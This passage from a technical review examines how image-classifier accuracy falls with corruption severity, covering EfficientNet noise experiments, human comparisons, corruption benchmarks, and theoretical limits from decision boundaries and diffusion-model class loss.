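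To look for the narrowing, Seidler and Abel trained smaller EfficientNets, starting at about 10,000 parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. They measured the width $\Delta$ of the transition as the gap between the noise levels at which accuracy crosses a high and a low mark, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Over a thousandfold range in the number of parameters $N$, the width followed a power law:

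$$\Delta \propto N^{-0.27}$$

A network with ten times as many parameters would then have a transition about half as wide.

The noise schedule shows what a classifier has to work with at the critical step. In the standard form of the process, the image after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t}(1-\beta_i),$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and Seidler and Abel set $\beta_i = 0.0001 + 0.000004\,i$. For small $\beta_i$, the logarithm of the product is close to minus the sum of the $\beta_i$. Up to step 1,846 they add up to about 0.185 + 6.819 = 7.0, so $\bar\alpha$ is about $e^{-7}$, or 0.0009. Its square root is 0.03, which means that each pixel keeps 3% of its original value.

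| Step | Share of each pixel value left | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.94 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1,846 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 1.00 |

The paper also prints the formula without the square roots, and that version would leave only 0.09% at the critical step.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise at step 1,846 is nearly 90 times as strong, relative to the picture, as at level 5 of ImageNet-C. Almost nothing would then be left to recognise, so it would be unsurprising that eight networks fail at the same step. It is harder to explain why they didn't fail much earlier. On the same assumption, the noise passes level 5 near step 240, and by step 1,000 it is about seven times as strong as at level 5. Classifiers that never trained on such noise should have little accuracy left to lose by then.

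One possible explanation is the pixel scale. Seidler and Abel took their networks from Keras, a software library whose EfficientNets expect pixel values from 0 to 255. If they added the same noise to images on that scale, step 1,846 would produce an almost black picture, with a brightest value of about 8 and noise of about one grey level. The test would then measure tolerance of extreme darkening as much as of noise. The paper lacks the detail to confirm this. Seidler and Abel also describe the test images inconsistently, as Imagenette (a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes) in one passage and as the full set of 50,000 ImageNet validation images in another.

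Even if the noise was exactly as described, the case for a phase transition is weak. On the plot's logarithmic axis, steps 1,000 to 2,000 take up about 8% of the width, compared with 20% on a linear axis. The image's share falls from 35% to 1.6% over those steps, so the "sharp" transition covers most of the image's disappearance.

Finite-size theory also requires a common critical step and a power law in the same system, but the evidence for each comes from different networks tested on different images. Many of the small networks have poor accuracy even on clean images, and the paper gives no rule for measuring the width when a network never reaches the upper mark. Larger EfficientNets are more accurate on clean images, so if all EfficientNets reach zero at the same step, accuracy has to fall more steeply for the larger ones.

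All the networks are EfficientNets, a family in which depth, width and input resolution grow together. Seidler and Abel acknowledge that they can't yet name other models that would behave the same way. Their result is good evidence that larger EfficientNets have steeper curves on this axis, but not that all image classifiers fail at the same noise level.

### People and networks on the same scale

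In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave people and classifiers the same task. They recruited 7,718 participants online and used 14 corruptions, including four kinds of noise, several blurs, frost and changes of colour or brightness. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000-class answers to the same 16 categories. They count 21 networks but list only 19.

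The severity scale is *visual change*. It builds on visual information fidelity (VIF), a metric that estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the clean image survives in the corrupted one:

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

Visual change is measured from 0, meaning no loss of quality, to 1, meaning no visual information is left. Shen and colleagues drew corruption strengths at random, sorted the images into 40 narrow bands of visual change, and fitted a smooth accuracy curve that cannot rise as visual change increases. This method reduces random variation, but it also hides any real recovery in accuracy and makes any sudden drop look more gradual.

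Human accuracy declines slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point. The human curves for the four kinds of noise are statistically indistinguishable from one another, as are those for five kinds of blur. Other corruptions have different turning points and slopes.

Part of this shape comes from the scale. Visual change can't exceed 1 however strong the noise becomes, so the last stretch of the axis covers a very wide range of noise strengths, and any viewer's accuracy has to collapse somewhere within it. This doesn't distort comparisons between people and networks at the same visual change.

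Under uniform noise, human accuracy begins to fall at a visual change of about 0.8. Up to that point, DeiT-B, a vision transformer, is closer to human accuracy than the smaller DeiT-S. Beyond it, DeiT-B's accuracy drops rapidly and ends up far below that of DeiT-S. DeiT-B is therefore the better choice for light and moderate noise, but not for very heavy noise. Larger networks also drop more steeply among the EfficientNets, though a single pair of DeiT networks is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

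Three networks, DeiT-B, the largest DINOv2 and a ConvNeXt trained to resist adversarial attacks, were more accurate than people when Gaussian noise produced a visual change above 0.85, though mostly by small margins. Networks were more accurate under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise, while people's accuracy did not differ measurably between the two.

No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Shen and colleagues gave participants a fifth of a second to view each picture to make the comparison fair, but people would probably recognise more in a noisy picture if they could study it. A security guard can look at a still frame for longer, so the networks' lead above 0.85 may not carry over to such work.

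### Exposure, blur and missing pixels

Testers noticed early that the shape of the curve depends on the type of corruption. Dodge and Karam tested neural networks on degraded pictures in 2016. In *AQuA* (2021), Paul, Drolia and colleagues compared several ImageNet classifiers to decide which video frames to send on for analysis. They varied a brightness index, on which 1 is the original picture. Accuracy started at about 90% and stayed near that level under modest changes in either direction, but it dropped steeply once the index exceeded 1.25.

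Even slight motion blur or defocus blur reduced accuracy, which declined almost linearly with no such plateau. Four other classifiers showed similar trends. A camera operator could therefore allow some error in exposure with little loss of accuracy, but any blur would reduce it.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* makes it possible to compare more corruptions on a single recent classifier. DCBM, the concept-based classifier from the noise example above, reads its concepts from the output of CLIP ViT-B/16. It classifies 70% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and its accuracy at each level, in percent, is as follows:

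| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 57 | 48 | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | 58 | 53 | 49 | 37 | 24 |
| Fog | 56 | 52 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| Masked patch | 65 | 63 | 60 | 55 | 47 |
| Dead pixels | 58 | 45 | 35 | 29 | 23 |

Motion blur lowers accuracy by 6 to 14 points at each step, including the step from the clean picture to level 1, with no single steep drop. Under JPEG compression, the loss per decibel of PSNR grows steadily from 5 points at the start to 10 at the end. The JPEG curve looks flatter in the middle, with accuracy falling by only 4 points between levels 2 and 3 and then by 12 at the next step, partly because the levels are unevenly spaced. Levels 2 and 3 are only 0.6 dB apart, while the next step is 1.4 dB.

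The last two rows have natural scales. The masked patch covers 2, 5, 10, 18 and 30% of the picture. Accuracy falls by 5 points when the first 2% is covered, then by 0.6 to 0.7 points for each further percentage point of covered area, up to 30%. This later decline is very close to proportional, much more clearly so than AgroVisNet's decline under brightening.

Accuracy drops steeply with the first dead pixels, then declines more gradually. The simulation switches off 1, 3, 7, 13 and 22% of the pixels at random. The first 1% lowers accuracy by 12 points, but between 13% and 22%, each additional percentage point of dead pixels lowers it by less than 0.7 points. Scattered dead pixels reduce accuracy more than a patch that hides twice as much of the picture. A test that began at 7% would miss about three quarters of the accuracy loss.

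How steeply accuracy drops also depends on the task. A DCBM built for CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, uses the same CLIP encoder. Under motion blur, its accuracy falls from 76% on clean pictures to 63, 48, 28, 14 and 9% at the five successive severity levels. The largest drop between levels is 20 points, compared with 14 on ImageNet. Telling similar birds apart may depend more on the fine detail that blur removes.

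Accuracy can also plateau because the test images get no more corrupted from one level to the next. In the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, motion blur has the same average PSNR and SSIM at levels 3 and 4, and DCBM's accuracy is 79% at both. Level 1 fog is far weaker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, with a PSNR of 26 dB compared with 14 dB. It doesn't reduce DCBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but reduces it by 14 points on ImageNet, which a reader comparing only the level numbers might mistake for a difference in robustness.

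### Newer encoders and other tasks

Many recent classifiers consist of a large pretrained encoder with a small classifier on top. Published results for these encoders often don't break accuracy down by severity level. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced Meta's encoder of that name, reports that the encoder was more robust on ImageNet-C than any other in its comparison. But a ranking on the whole benchmark doesn't show whether DINOv3's accuracy starts to fall at a higher severity, falls more gradually, or both.

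*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports a nearly flat curve on a different task, marking the parts of a photograph that someone has tampered with. The DINOv3 model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely marked pixels and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 at the strongest Gaussian noise tested. The curve doesn't show whether the model tolerates noise very well or the test stopped before the noise was strong enough to cause a drop.

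The number of classes may determine how much corruption CLIP tolerates before its accuracy drops. In *SwordBench*, a classifier built on CLIP ViT-L/14 chooses among only ten ImageNet classes, and its accuracy drops visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise. DCBM, which chooses among 1,000 classes, already loses 16 points at level 1 of Gaussian noise. The comparison isn't clean because SwordBench also uses a larger encoder, but a classifier with fewer classes to choose from should be more likely to pick the right one when the image is degraded.

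*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) compares CLIP, an open reproduction of it called OpenCLIP, and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. Each classifier returns a list of classes that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The table shows how often the list contained it, averaged over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur.

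| Encoder | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

These declines look gentle, especially CLIP's, but the lists grew at the same time. Under level 5 noise they contained 146 to 271 classes on average, so a list that included the right class was often of little use. Despite their size, SigLIP's lists included the right class only 53% of the time under that noise. Top-1 accuracy, which allows a single answer, can fall much further than these figures do.

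Accuracy also drops steeply in related tasks. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests programs that trace the outlines of camouflaged animals. Two of them, PFNet and ZoomNet, lose much of their accuracy when blur increases from level 3 to level 4.

*SnapBench* (2026), a test of search by photograph, divides its corruptions into "gradual" and "cliff" types by how performance changes over three severity levels. The cliff types are mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling and cropping. At the highest level, human checkers could identify the target in only 10% of those images. *SnapBench* treats a smooth decline as a sign of a weak model and a late, sharp drop as a sign that the picture has lost its information. This doesn't hold in general, because ConvNeXt's performance dropped sharply on paintings where DeiT3's declined gradually, which means the paintings still contained at least some of the information.

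Verbal descriptions of a curve can also mislead. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) measures the confidence of NudeNet, a nudity detector, under increasing Gaussian noise. Confidence is 0.77 without noise and 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 at noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The paper describes these same figures as "graceful degradation" and as containing a "severe drop". The decline accelerates on this scale, with successive equal steps of noise lowering confidence by 0.09, 0.17 and 0.26.

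Accuracy curves are harder to interpret when a model can decline to answer, as in some medical tests. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) lets medical vision-language models answer that they don't know. It applies noise and blur at 13 increasing strengths, followed by a black image, and counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Accuracy alone would fall just as steeply whether a model started to abstain or to guess, although a wrong diagnosis is usually far more dangerous than none.

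The table brings together the clearest results.

| Corruption or change | Model | Severity scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated snow | ImageNet classifiers | generator setting, 0 to 2.5 | failures accumulate gradually |
| Cartoon style | ImageNet classifiers | generator setting, 0 to 2.5 | failures cluster near 1.5 |
| Painting style | ConvNeXt | generator setting, 0 to 2.5 | sharp rise in failures at 1.5 |
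| Painting style | DeiT3 | generator setting, 0 to 2.5 | failures accumulate gradually |
| Diffusion noise | EfficientNet B0 to B7 | step number, logarithmic axis | steep drop between 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Noise and blur | people, 200 ms per picture | visual change, 0 to 1 | slow decline, then a faster one |
| Uniform noise | DeiT-B | visual change, 0 to 1 | steep drop past 0.8 |
| Overexposure | ImageNet classifiers | brightness index | tolerance, then a steep drop past 1.25 |
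| Motion and defocus blur | ImageNet classifiers | degree of blur | almost linear decline |
| Masked patch | DCBM | share of the picture covered | proportional decline after the first 2% |
| Dead pixels | DCBM | share of pixels lost | early loss that levels off |
| Blur | PFNet and ZoomNet (outlining) | levels 1 to 5 | steep drop between 3 and 4 |
| Gaussian noise | DINOv3 (tampering) | noise variance | nearly flat over the tested range |

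## Steep drops that even a good classifier shows

Corruption can erase the difference between classes over a short range of severity, making even the best possible classifier lose accuracy steeply, so a steep drop doesn't prove that a classifier is faulty. In a few simple cases, a short calculation gives the exact best possible accuracy, a baseline for judging measured curves.

### The slope as a count of failures

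Let $S$ be the failure point of a randomly chosen test image, with $S=0$ if the classifier gets even the clean image wrong. As long as no image recovers after its first error, accuracy at severity $s$ is the share of images that haven't yet failed:

$$A(s)=\mathbb{P}(S>s), \qquad -A'(s)=f(s)$$

Here $f$ is the density of failure points, so the accuracy lost per unit of severity is the share of images that fail in that unit. Take two classifiers that get every clean image right. One has failure points spread evenly from 0 to 10, so its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points per unit. The other's failure points all lie between 4.5 and 5.5, so its accuracy stays at 100% until severity 4.5 and reaches zero by 5.5. Both average 50% accuracy over the range. Dünkel and colleagues found an example of each, with snow and the cartoon style.

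Some images recover at a higher severity. If $R(s)$ is the share of images that failed earlier but are right again at $s$, then

$$A(s)=\mathbb{P}(S>s)+R(s)$$

and the slope is the rate of recoveries minus the rate of failures. A flat stretch can then mean that no answers change, or that as many images recover as fail. To tell these apart, a tester has to keep the answer for each image and not just the total.

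Recoveries can even outnumber failures. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of random noise. The network trained with the most noise correctly classified 82.0% of clean test images and 85.4% of images with that much noise. So at least 3.4% of all test images must have gone from wrong to right, which is almost a fifth of those it first got wrong. Siedel and colleagues think this happens because misclassified images tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where a small change in any direction may alter the answer.

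### One flat boundary

The simplest classifier has two classes and a flat boundary between them. A clean image lies on the correct side, at distance $d$ from the boundary. This is its *boundary distance*, measured in pixel space, where each pixel value is one coordinate. Gaussian noise that runs parallel to the boundary changes nothing. The part that points towards the boundary is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the noise on each coordinate. The chance of an error is therefore

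$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error})=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $d/4$ | $d/3$ | $d/2$ | $d$ | $2d$ | $4d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 40.1% |

So a plateau needs no special mechanism. Doubling the noise from $d/4$ to $d/2$ multiplies the error by about 700 but still leaves accuracy at nearly 98%. The next two doublings lower accuracy by 14 and then 15 percentage points. After that, the curve levels off towards 50%, which is chance for two classes.

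The same result follows from failure points. Fix one noise pattern and turn up its strength. If the pattern has a component $z$ towards the boundary when $\sigma=1$, the image crosses at $\sigma=d/z$. If $z$ is negative, the image moves away from the boundary and never fails. Over many patterns, the density of failure points is

$$f(\sigma)=\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(d/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It peaks at $\sigma=d/\sqrt2$, or about $0.71d$, which is where accuracy falls fastest. The failure points are spread out here only because noise patterns differ. In a real test set the boundary distances differ too, which spreads them further and makes the decline more gradual.

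### Why random noise has to be so strong

Almost none of the noise in this example is in the direction of the boundary. A 224-pixel colour image has $D = 150{,}528$ coordinates, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ moves it a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt D$, or $388\sigma$, but only about $\sigma$ along the line to the boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can reach it by moving the image a distance $d$ straight towards it. For random noise to reach it, $\sigma$ must be comparable to $d$, which makes the total change hundreds of times as long.

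Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this factor of about $\sqrt D$ also holds for curved boundaries, as long as they don't curve too much near the image. Their theorem also covers cases between noise and attack, where the attacker may use only combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The shortest change that alters the classifier's output is then about $\sqrt{D/m}$ times the boundary distance.

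They tested this on four networks, including two trained on ImageNet, with $m$ ranging from a hundredth of the dimensions to all of them. The average length of the required change was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. When $m$ is a hundredth of the dimensions, the required change is therefore only about ten times the distance to the boundary. These measurements are good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat close to the images, though they don't include purely random noise, where $m=1$ and the theorem's bounds are much looser.

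Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relation in the other direction. If a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies are wrong, a flat boundary must lie at

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With an error of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, the boundary distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. The classifier is therefore right on 99% of images at about that distance, even though the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

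To check this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. A network trained to resist attacks deviated most, with boundaries farther away than predicted.

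One panda picture shows how the prediction can go wrong. At $\sigma=0.08$, the network labeled 0.1% of the picture's noisy copies "miniature poodle", which would put a flat poodle boundary at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.19, reasonably close to that estimate. But an attack free to choose any class found an error at only 0.024, where the label changed to "indri", a kind of lemur. If the indri boundary were flat and that close, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the network misclassified far more than 0.1% of the copies, or the indri boundary curves away from the picture.

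The calculation also depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but only 10% accurate on the published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, even though people can hardly see the difference. A small change with the wrong structure can lower accuracy more than a much larger random one, so boundary distance and size of change can't predict a curve for compression or blur.

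### A thousand classes

With only two classes, even the best classifier's accuracy under noise declines rather gently. More classes make the drop much steeper.

In a simple model, each class has a single noise-free image, its template. All templates have the same length $a$, measured from a common centre, and are at right angles to one another, so every pair is equally far apart. A test image is one template plus Gaussian noise. If all classes are equally common, the best possible classifier compares the image with every template and chooses the best match.

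Divided by $\sigma$, the match score of the correct class is $a/\sigma+Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The scores of the wrong classes are independent standard normal variables. With 1,000 classes, the correct score has to beat 999 others, so

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(Z+a/\sigma)^{999}\big]$$

The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, along with the accuracy for 2 and 10 classes under the same noise.

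| Noise $\sigma$ | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a/6$ | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| $a/5$ | 100 | 99.8 | 95 |
| $a/4$ | 99.8 | 98 | 76 |
| $a/3$ | 98 | 90 | 41 |
| $a/2$ | 92 | 67 | 12 |
| $a$ | 76 | 34 | 2 |

When the noise becomes two and a half times as strong, accuracy on the 1,000-class problem falls from 95% to 12%, while accuracy with two classes is still 92%. With 1,000 classes, the correct class's score must exceed the largest of 999 others. The largest of 999 standard normal variables is nearly always close to 3.2, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35, so the correct class faces almost the same threshold every time, and accuracy passes 50% when $a/\sigma$ falls to about 3.2.

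This supports the earlier guess that a classifier choosing among ten ImageNet classes should stay accurate under more severe corruption than one choosing among 1,000. The example doesn't predict where either will fail, because real classes aren't single pictures at equal distances. Two species of frog look much more alike than a frog and a school bus. A classifier would confuse the most similar classes first and the most distinct ones last, so a real curve should start to fall at a lower severity than the example's and decline over a wider range.

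### Noise that leaves perfect classification possible

For any given set of images, there is a calculable noise limit below which errors are avoidable in principle. Siedel and colleagues take the two most similar images from different classes and measure the largest difference between them in any single pixel value. Half of that difference is the limit, $\varepsilon_{\min}$. If noise changes every value by less than this, noisy copies of images from different classes can't coincide, so some rule could still label all of them correctly.

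For CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.106 on the 0–1 scale, or 27 grey levels out of 255. Siedel and colleagues added noise drawn evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ and tested a network trained without noise:

| Noise range $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 91.7 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 76.7 | 59.3 | 37.5 |

At the limit, the network has lost 32 points of accuracy, all of them avoidable in principle. Accuracy falls at the same rate just below and just above the limit, by 4.9 points per 0.01 of noise.

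That isn't surprising, because a single pair of images sets the limit for the whole collection. Even for that pair, noise slightly above the limit makes the two sets of noisy copies overlap only in a tiny corner, and a random copy lands there only if all 3,072 of its values fall in the overlap. The images as a whole remain distinguishable well beyond $\varepsilon_{\min}$.

The limit $\varepsilon_{\min}$ gives a range in which the data don't force any errors, but it doesn't show how many errors a good training method could remove. The rule that labels every noisy copy correctly may need to store the clean test images and their labels, which a network trained on other images doesn't have.

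### When the image stops carrying the class

At some noise level the class is lost, and no method can recover it. Researchers who study diffusion models have looked for this level because it also matters for image generation. As a diffusion model removes noise, there is a point at which the image's class, such as panda or seashore, becomes fixed, which they call *speciation*. When noise is added instead, the class is lost at that same point.

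Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, analysed two classes in a very high-dimensional space. They assumed that the difference between the classes is the largest source of variation in the data and that the model removes noise perfectly. Under these assumptions, the class disappears when the noise is about as large as the variation between the classes. In their main example, two clouds of points, this happens when $\sigma$ equals half the distance between the clouds' centres. This is the flat-boundary example at $\sigma=d$, where the best classifier is still right 84% of the time.

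They nevertheless describe the change as a sharp threshold in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The sharpness comes from their horizontal axis, which shows diffusion time divided by its value at the threshold. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, gives the conversion from time $t$ to noise:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{e^{2t}-1}$$

At high noise, time is therefore roughly the logarithm of $\sigma$. The best classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 69% as the noise rises from $d/2$ to $2d$, whatever the number of dimensions. If $d$ is the square root of the number of dimensions, as in the example that Biroli and colleagues plot, this fourfold increase takes 30% as long as reaching the threshold with 10,000 dimensions and 15% as long with 100 million. As the number of dimensions grows, the curve gets steeper when plotted against time as a fraction of the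 threshold time, but keeps its shape when plotted against $\sigma/d$. Bozorgnia likewise calls the change smooth when the number of dimensions is fixed.

Biroli and colleagues tested the prediction with trained diffusion models on pairs of classes from four image collections. They started two independent denoising runs from the same noisy image and checked how often both ended in the same class. Agreement fell from 100% to 50% around the predicted time in every collection.

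They tested pandas and seashores at two image sizes. Their figures imply a threshold noise of 1.4 for images 16 pixels wide and 3.3 for images 32 pixels wide, in the units of their data. Independent noise averages out over more pixels, so the threshold should double when the width doubles, and it rose by a factor of 2.3. A noise limit measured at one resolution therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

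*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a more general criterion, under which two classes merge when the average evidence for the correct one falls to about the size of its random variation from image to image. For a flat boundary this again gives $\sigma=d$. But the class isn't always the first thing to separate or the last to disappear. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a mixture of pullover and coat pictures first splits along a direction that has little to do with the two labels, because coats differ more among themselves than from pullovers. For such a pair, the largest variation in the data is a poor guide to where a classifier will fail.

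### A threshold built from parts

Pictures of animals have more structure than two clouds of points. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) models an image as a tree. The class determines a few large parts, each part determines smaller parts, and so on down to the pixels. Every part has several interchangeable versions, but most combinations of small parts never occur. A damaged part can therefore often be inferred from its neighbours, just as a reader can fill in a missing letter.

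Let $p$ be the probability that the best possible method assigns to the true value of a small part. One level up, in an approximation that averages over possible sets of rules, the probability is

$$p'=\frac{r+cf(1-r)}{r+f(1-r)}, \qquad r=p^s, \quad c=\frac{m-1}{mv-1}$$

where $s$ is the number of smaller parts in each part, $m$ the number of versions, $v$ the number of possible values and $f=m/v^{s-1}$ the share of combinations that can occur. One of their settings has $s=2$, $m=8$, $v=32$ and ten levels, so a quarter of all combinations can occur. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these probabilities, in percent:

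| Level | 0 (smallest parts) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 (class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less noise | 35 | 41 | 54 | 74 | 90 | 97 |
| Slightly more noise | 25 | 21 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The threshold is about 29%. Above it, each level corrects more errors than it passes on, and the class is almost certain. Below it, errors accumulate and the probability of the class falls to chance, one in 32. The small parts themselves change only from 35% to 25%. The drop is sharper in a deeper tree, but it is a true threshold only with infinitely many levels. If $sf$ is greater than 1, neighbours help too little, and in a very deep tree even slight noise destroys the information about the class.

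Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real pictures by adding noise to 10,000 ImageNet images, removing it with a diffusion model, and using a ConvNeXt to compare each result with its original. The network's final class scores for the two images abruptly stopped matching near the middle of the 1,000-step noise process. Its early layers, which respond to small local features, changed smoothly. In one case, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears.

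This experiment doesn't measure classification accuracy. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) explains what such tests measure if the denoiser is ideal. The new image's class is a random draw from the classes that remain possible, so the test gives the chance that two such draws agree. If $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ given the noisy image, this chance is the sum of the $q_k^2$. A classifier would pick the largest $q_k$ and do at least as well. Because

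$$\sum_k q_k^2\;\le\;\max_k q_k\;\le\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k q_k^2},$$

an agreement of 50% means that the best accuracy lies between 50% and 71%. Agreement of 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 balanced classes, leaves at most 3%. So the best classifier may lose accuracy somewhat later than the denoising test suggests, but it can't escape the collapse.

That collapse happens at a very high noise level. If the diffusion model used the common linear noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise halfway through has a $\sigma$ of about 1.7 on the 0–1 scale, more than four times that of level 5 of ImageNet-C. The comparison is rough because ImageNet-C also clips its pixel values, which destroys some information, but it suggests that most ImageNet classifiers fail under Gaussian noise long before the class has vanished from the image. It also adds to the doubts about the common critical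 step that Seidler and Abel reported for EfficientNets, where the noise, taken at face value, would be almost 20 times stronger still.

### Steep drops inside a gradual average

Some classes can become indistinguishable at lower noise levels than others. In *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to estimate how much a noisy image reveals about its class. Very different classes, such as deer and cars, remained distinguishable at higher noise than more similar ones. The general criterion for merging classes also predicts that nested classes, such as breeds within a species, merge one after another.

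An average over such classes can look gradual even if every one of them collapses. Suppose a test has ten equally common classes. Accuracy on the first falls steadily from 100% to zero between severities 0 and 1, on the second between 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. Overall accuracy then falls in a straight line, by 10 points per unit of severity, although each class loses all 100 points within one unit. If each class instead fails all at once, the average falls in steps of 10 points, and a tester who measures at only five or six severities could easily mistake the steps for a line.

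That average gives little warning of a steep drop in the one class a user depends on. At severity 3.5, for example, overall accuracy is 65%, but accuracy on deer could be 100%, 50% or zero.

The overall curve is never steeper than the steepest class curve, because its slope is the average of the class slopes. If overall accuracy drops steeply, at least one class must drop at least as steeply. When the overall decline is gradual, individual classes may still drop steeply. The same is true of any other grouping, such as cameras, object sizes or times of day.

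### Right or wrong

Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a steady loss of evidence can look sudden. For example, a two-class classifier might give the correct class a probability between 0.91 and 0.99 on each of 100 clean pictures, and each step of severity might lower all of these probabilities by 0.10. After four steps they lie between 0.51 and 0.59, and every answer is still right. The fifth step lowers them to between 0.41 and 0.49, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero, although the mean probability of the correct class falls by the same 0.10 as before.

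Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't always exaggerate a drop. In the flat-boundary example, as $\sigma$ rises from $d/2$ to $d$, the mean probability that the best classifier assigns to the correct class falls by 19 points, from 96.6% to 77.5%. Accuracy falls by only 14 points, from 97.7% to 84.1%. The scoring matters most when many images have similar margins and lose them at a similar rate, as in the 100 pictures above.

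A similar dispute concerns language models, some of whose abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these "emergent abilities" result from the choice of metric. If a task counts as solved only when ten symbols in a row are correct, and each is independently correct with the same probability, raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. A score that gives credit for each correct symbol would rise only from 80% to 95%. The argument applies only partly to robustness curves. It is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside the network from a sudden change in accuracy. But if a camera system acts only on the predicted class, all 100 pictures in the example trigger the wrong action after the fifth step, no matter how smoothly the probabilities declined.

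## How features, normalisation and training place the drop

Networks often fail while an image still contains enough information to identify the object. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same moderately noisy images to ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. Networks trained on that kind of noise classified more than 70% of the images correctly. Networks trained on eight other distortions, all of which they handled well, classified only 11 to 14% correctly, where guessing would give 6.25%. Since the first group's accuracy shows that the noisy images were still usable, the second group's early failure came from what those networks had learned.

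The corruption severity at which accuracy drops depends on which image details a network relies on, how it scales its internal signals, what it outputs when those signals weaken, and which corruptions it was trained on.

### Reliance on fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves, which have a low *spatial frequency*, make up broad areas of light and dark, while fast waves supply fur, lettering and sharp edges. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. If the image has strength $a/k$ at frequency $k$ and the noise has strength $b\sigma$, the two are equal at

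$$k^*=\frac{a}{b\sigma}$$

Above $k^*$, the noise is stronger than the image. Doubling the noise halves $k^*$, so increasing noise obscures the finest detail first and coarser patterns later.

Blur removes the same detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $w$ pixels multiplies each wave by $e^{-2\pi^2w^2k^2}$, where $k$ is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. With $w=1$, the blur keeps 95% of a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, 29% of one that repeats every 4 pixels and less than 1% of one that repeats every 2 pixels. Fog and contrast reduction mostly change the low frequencies.

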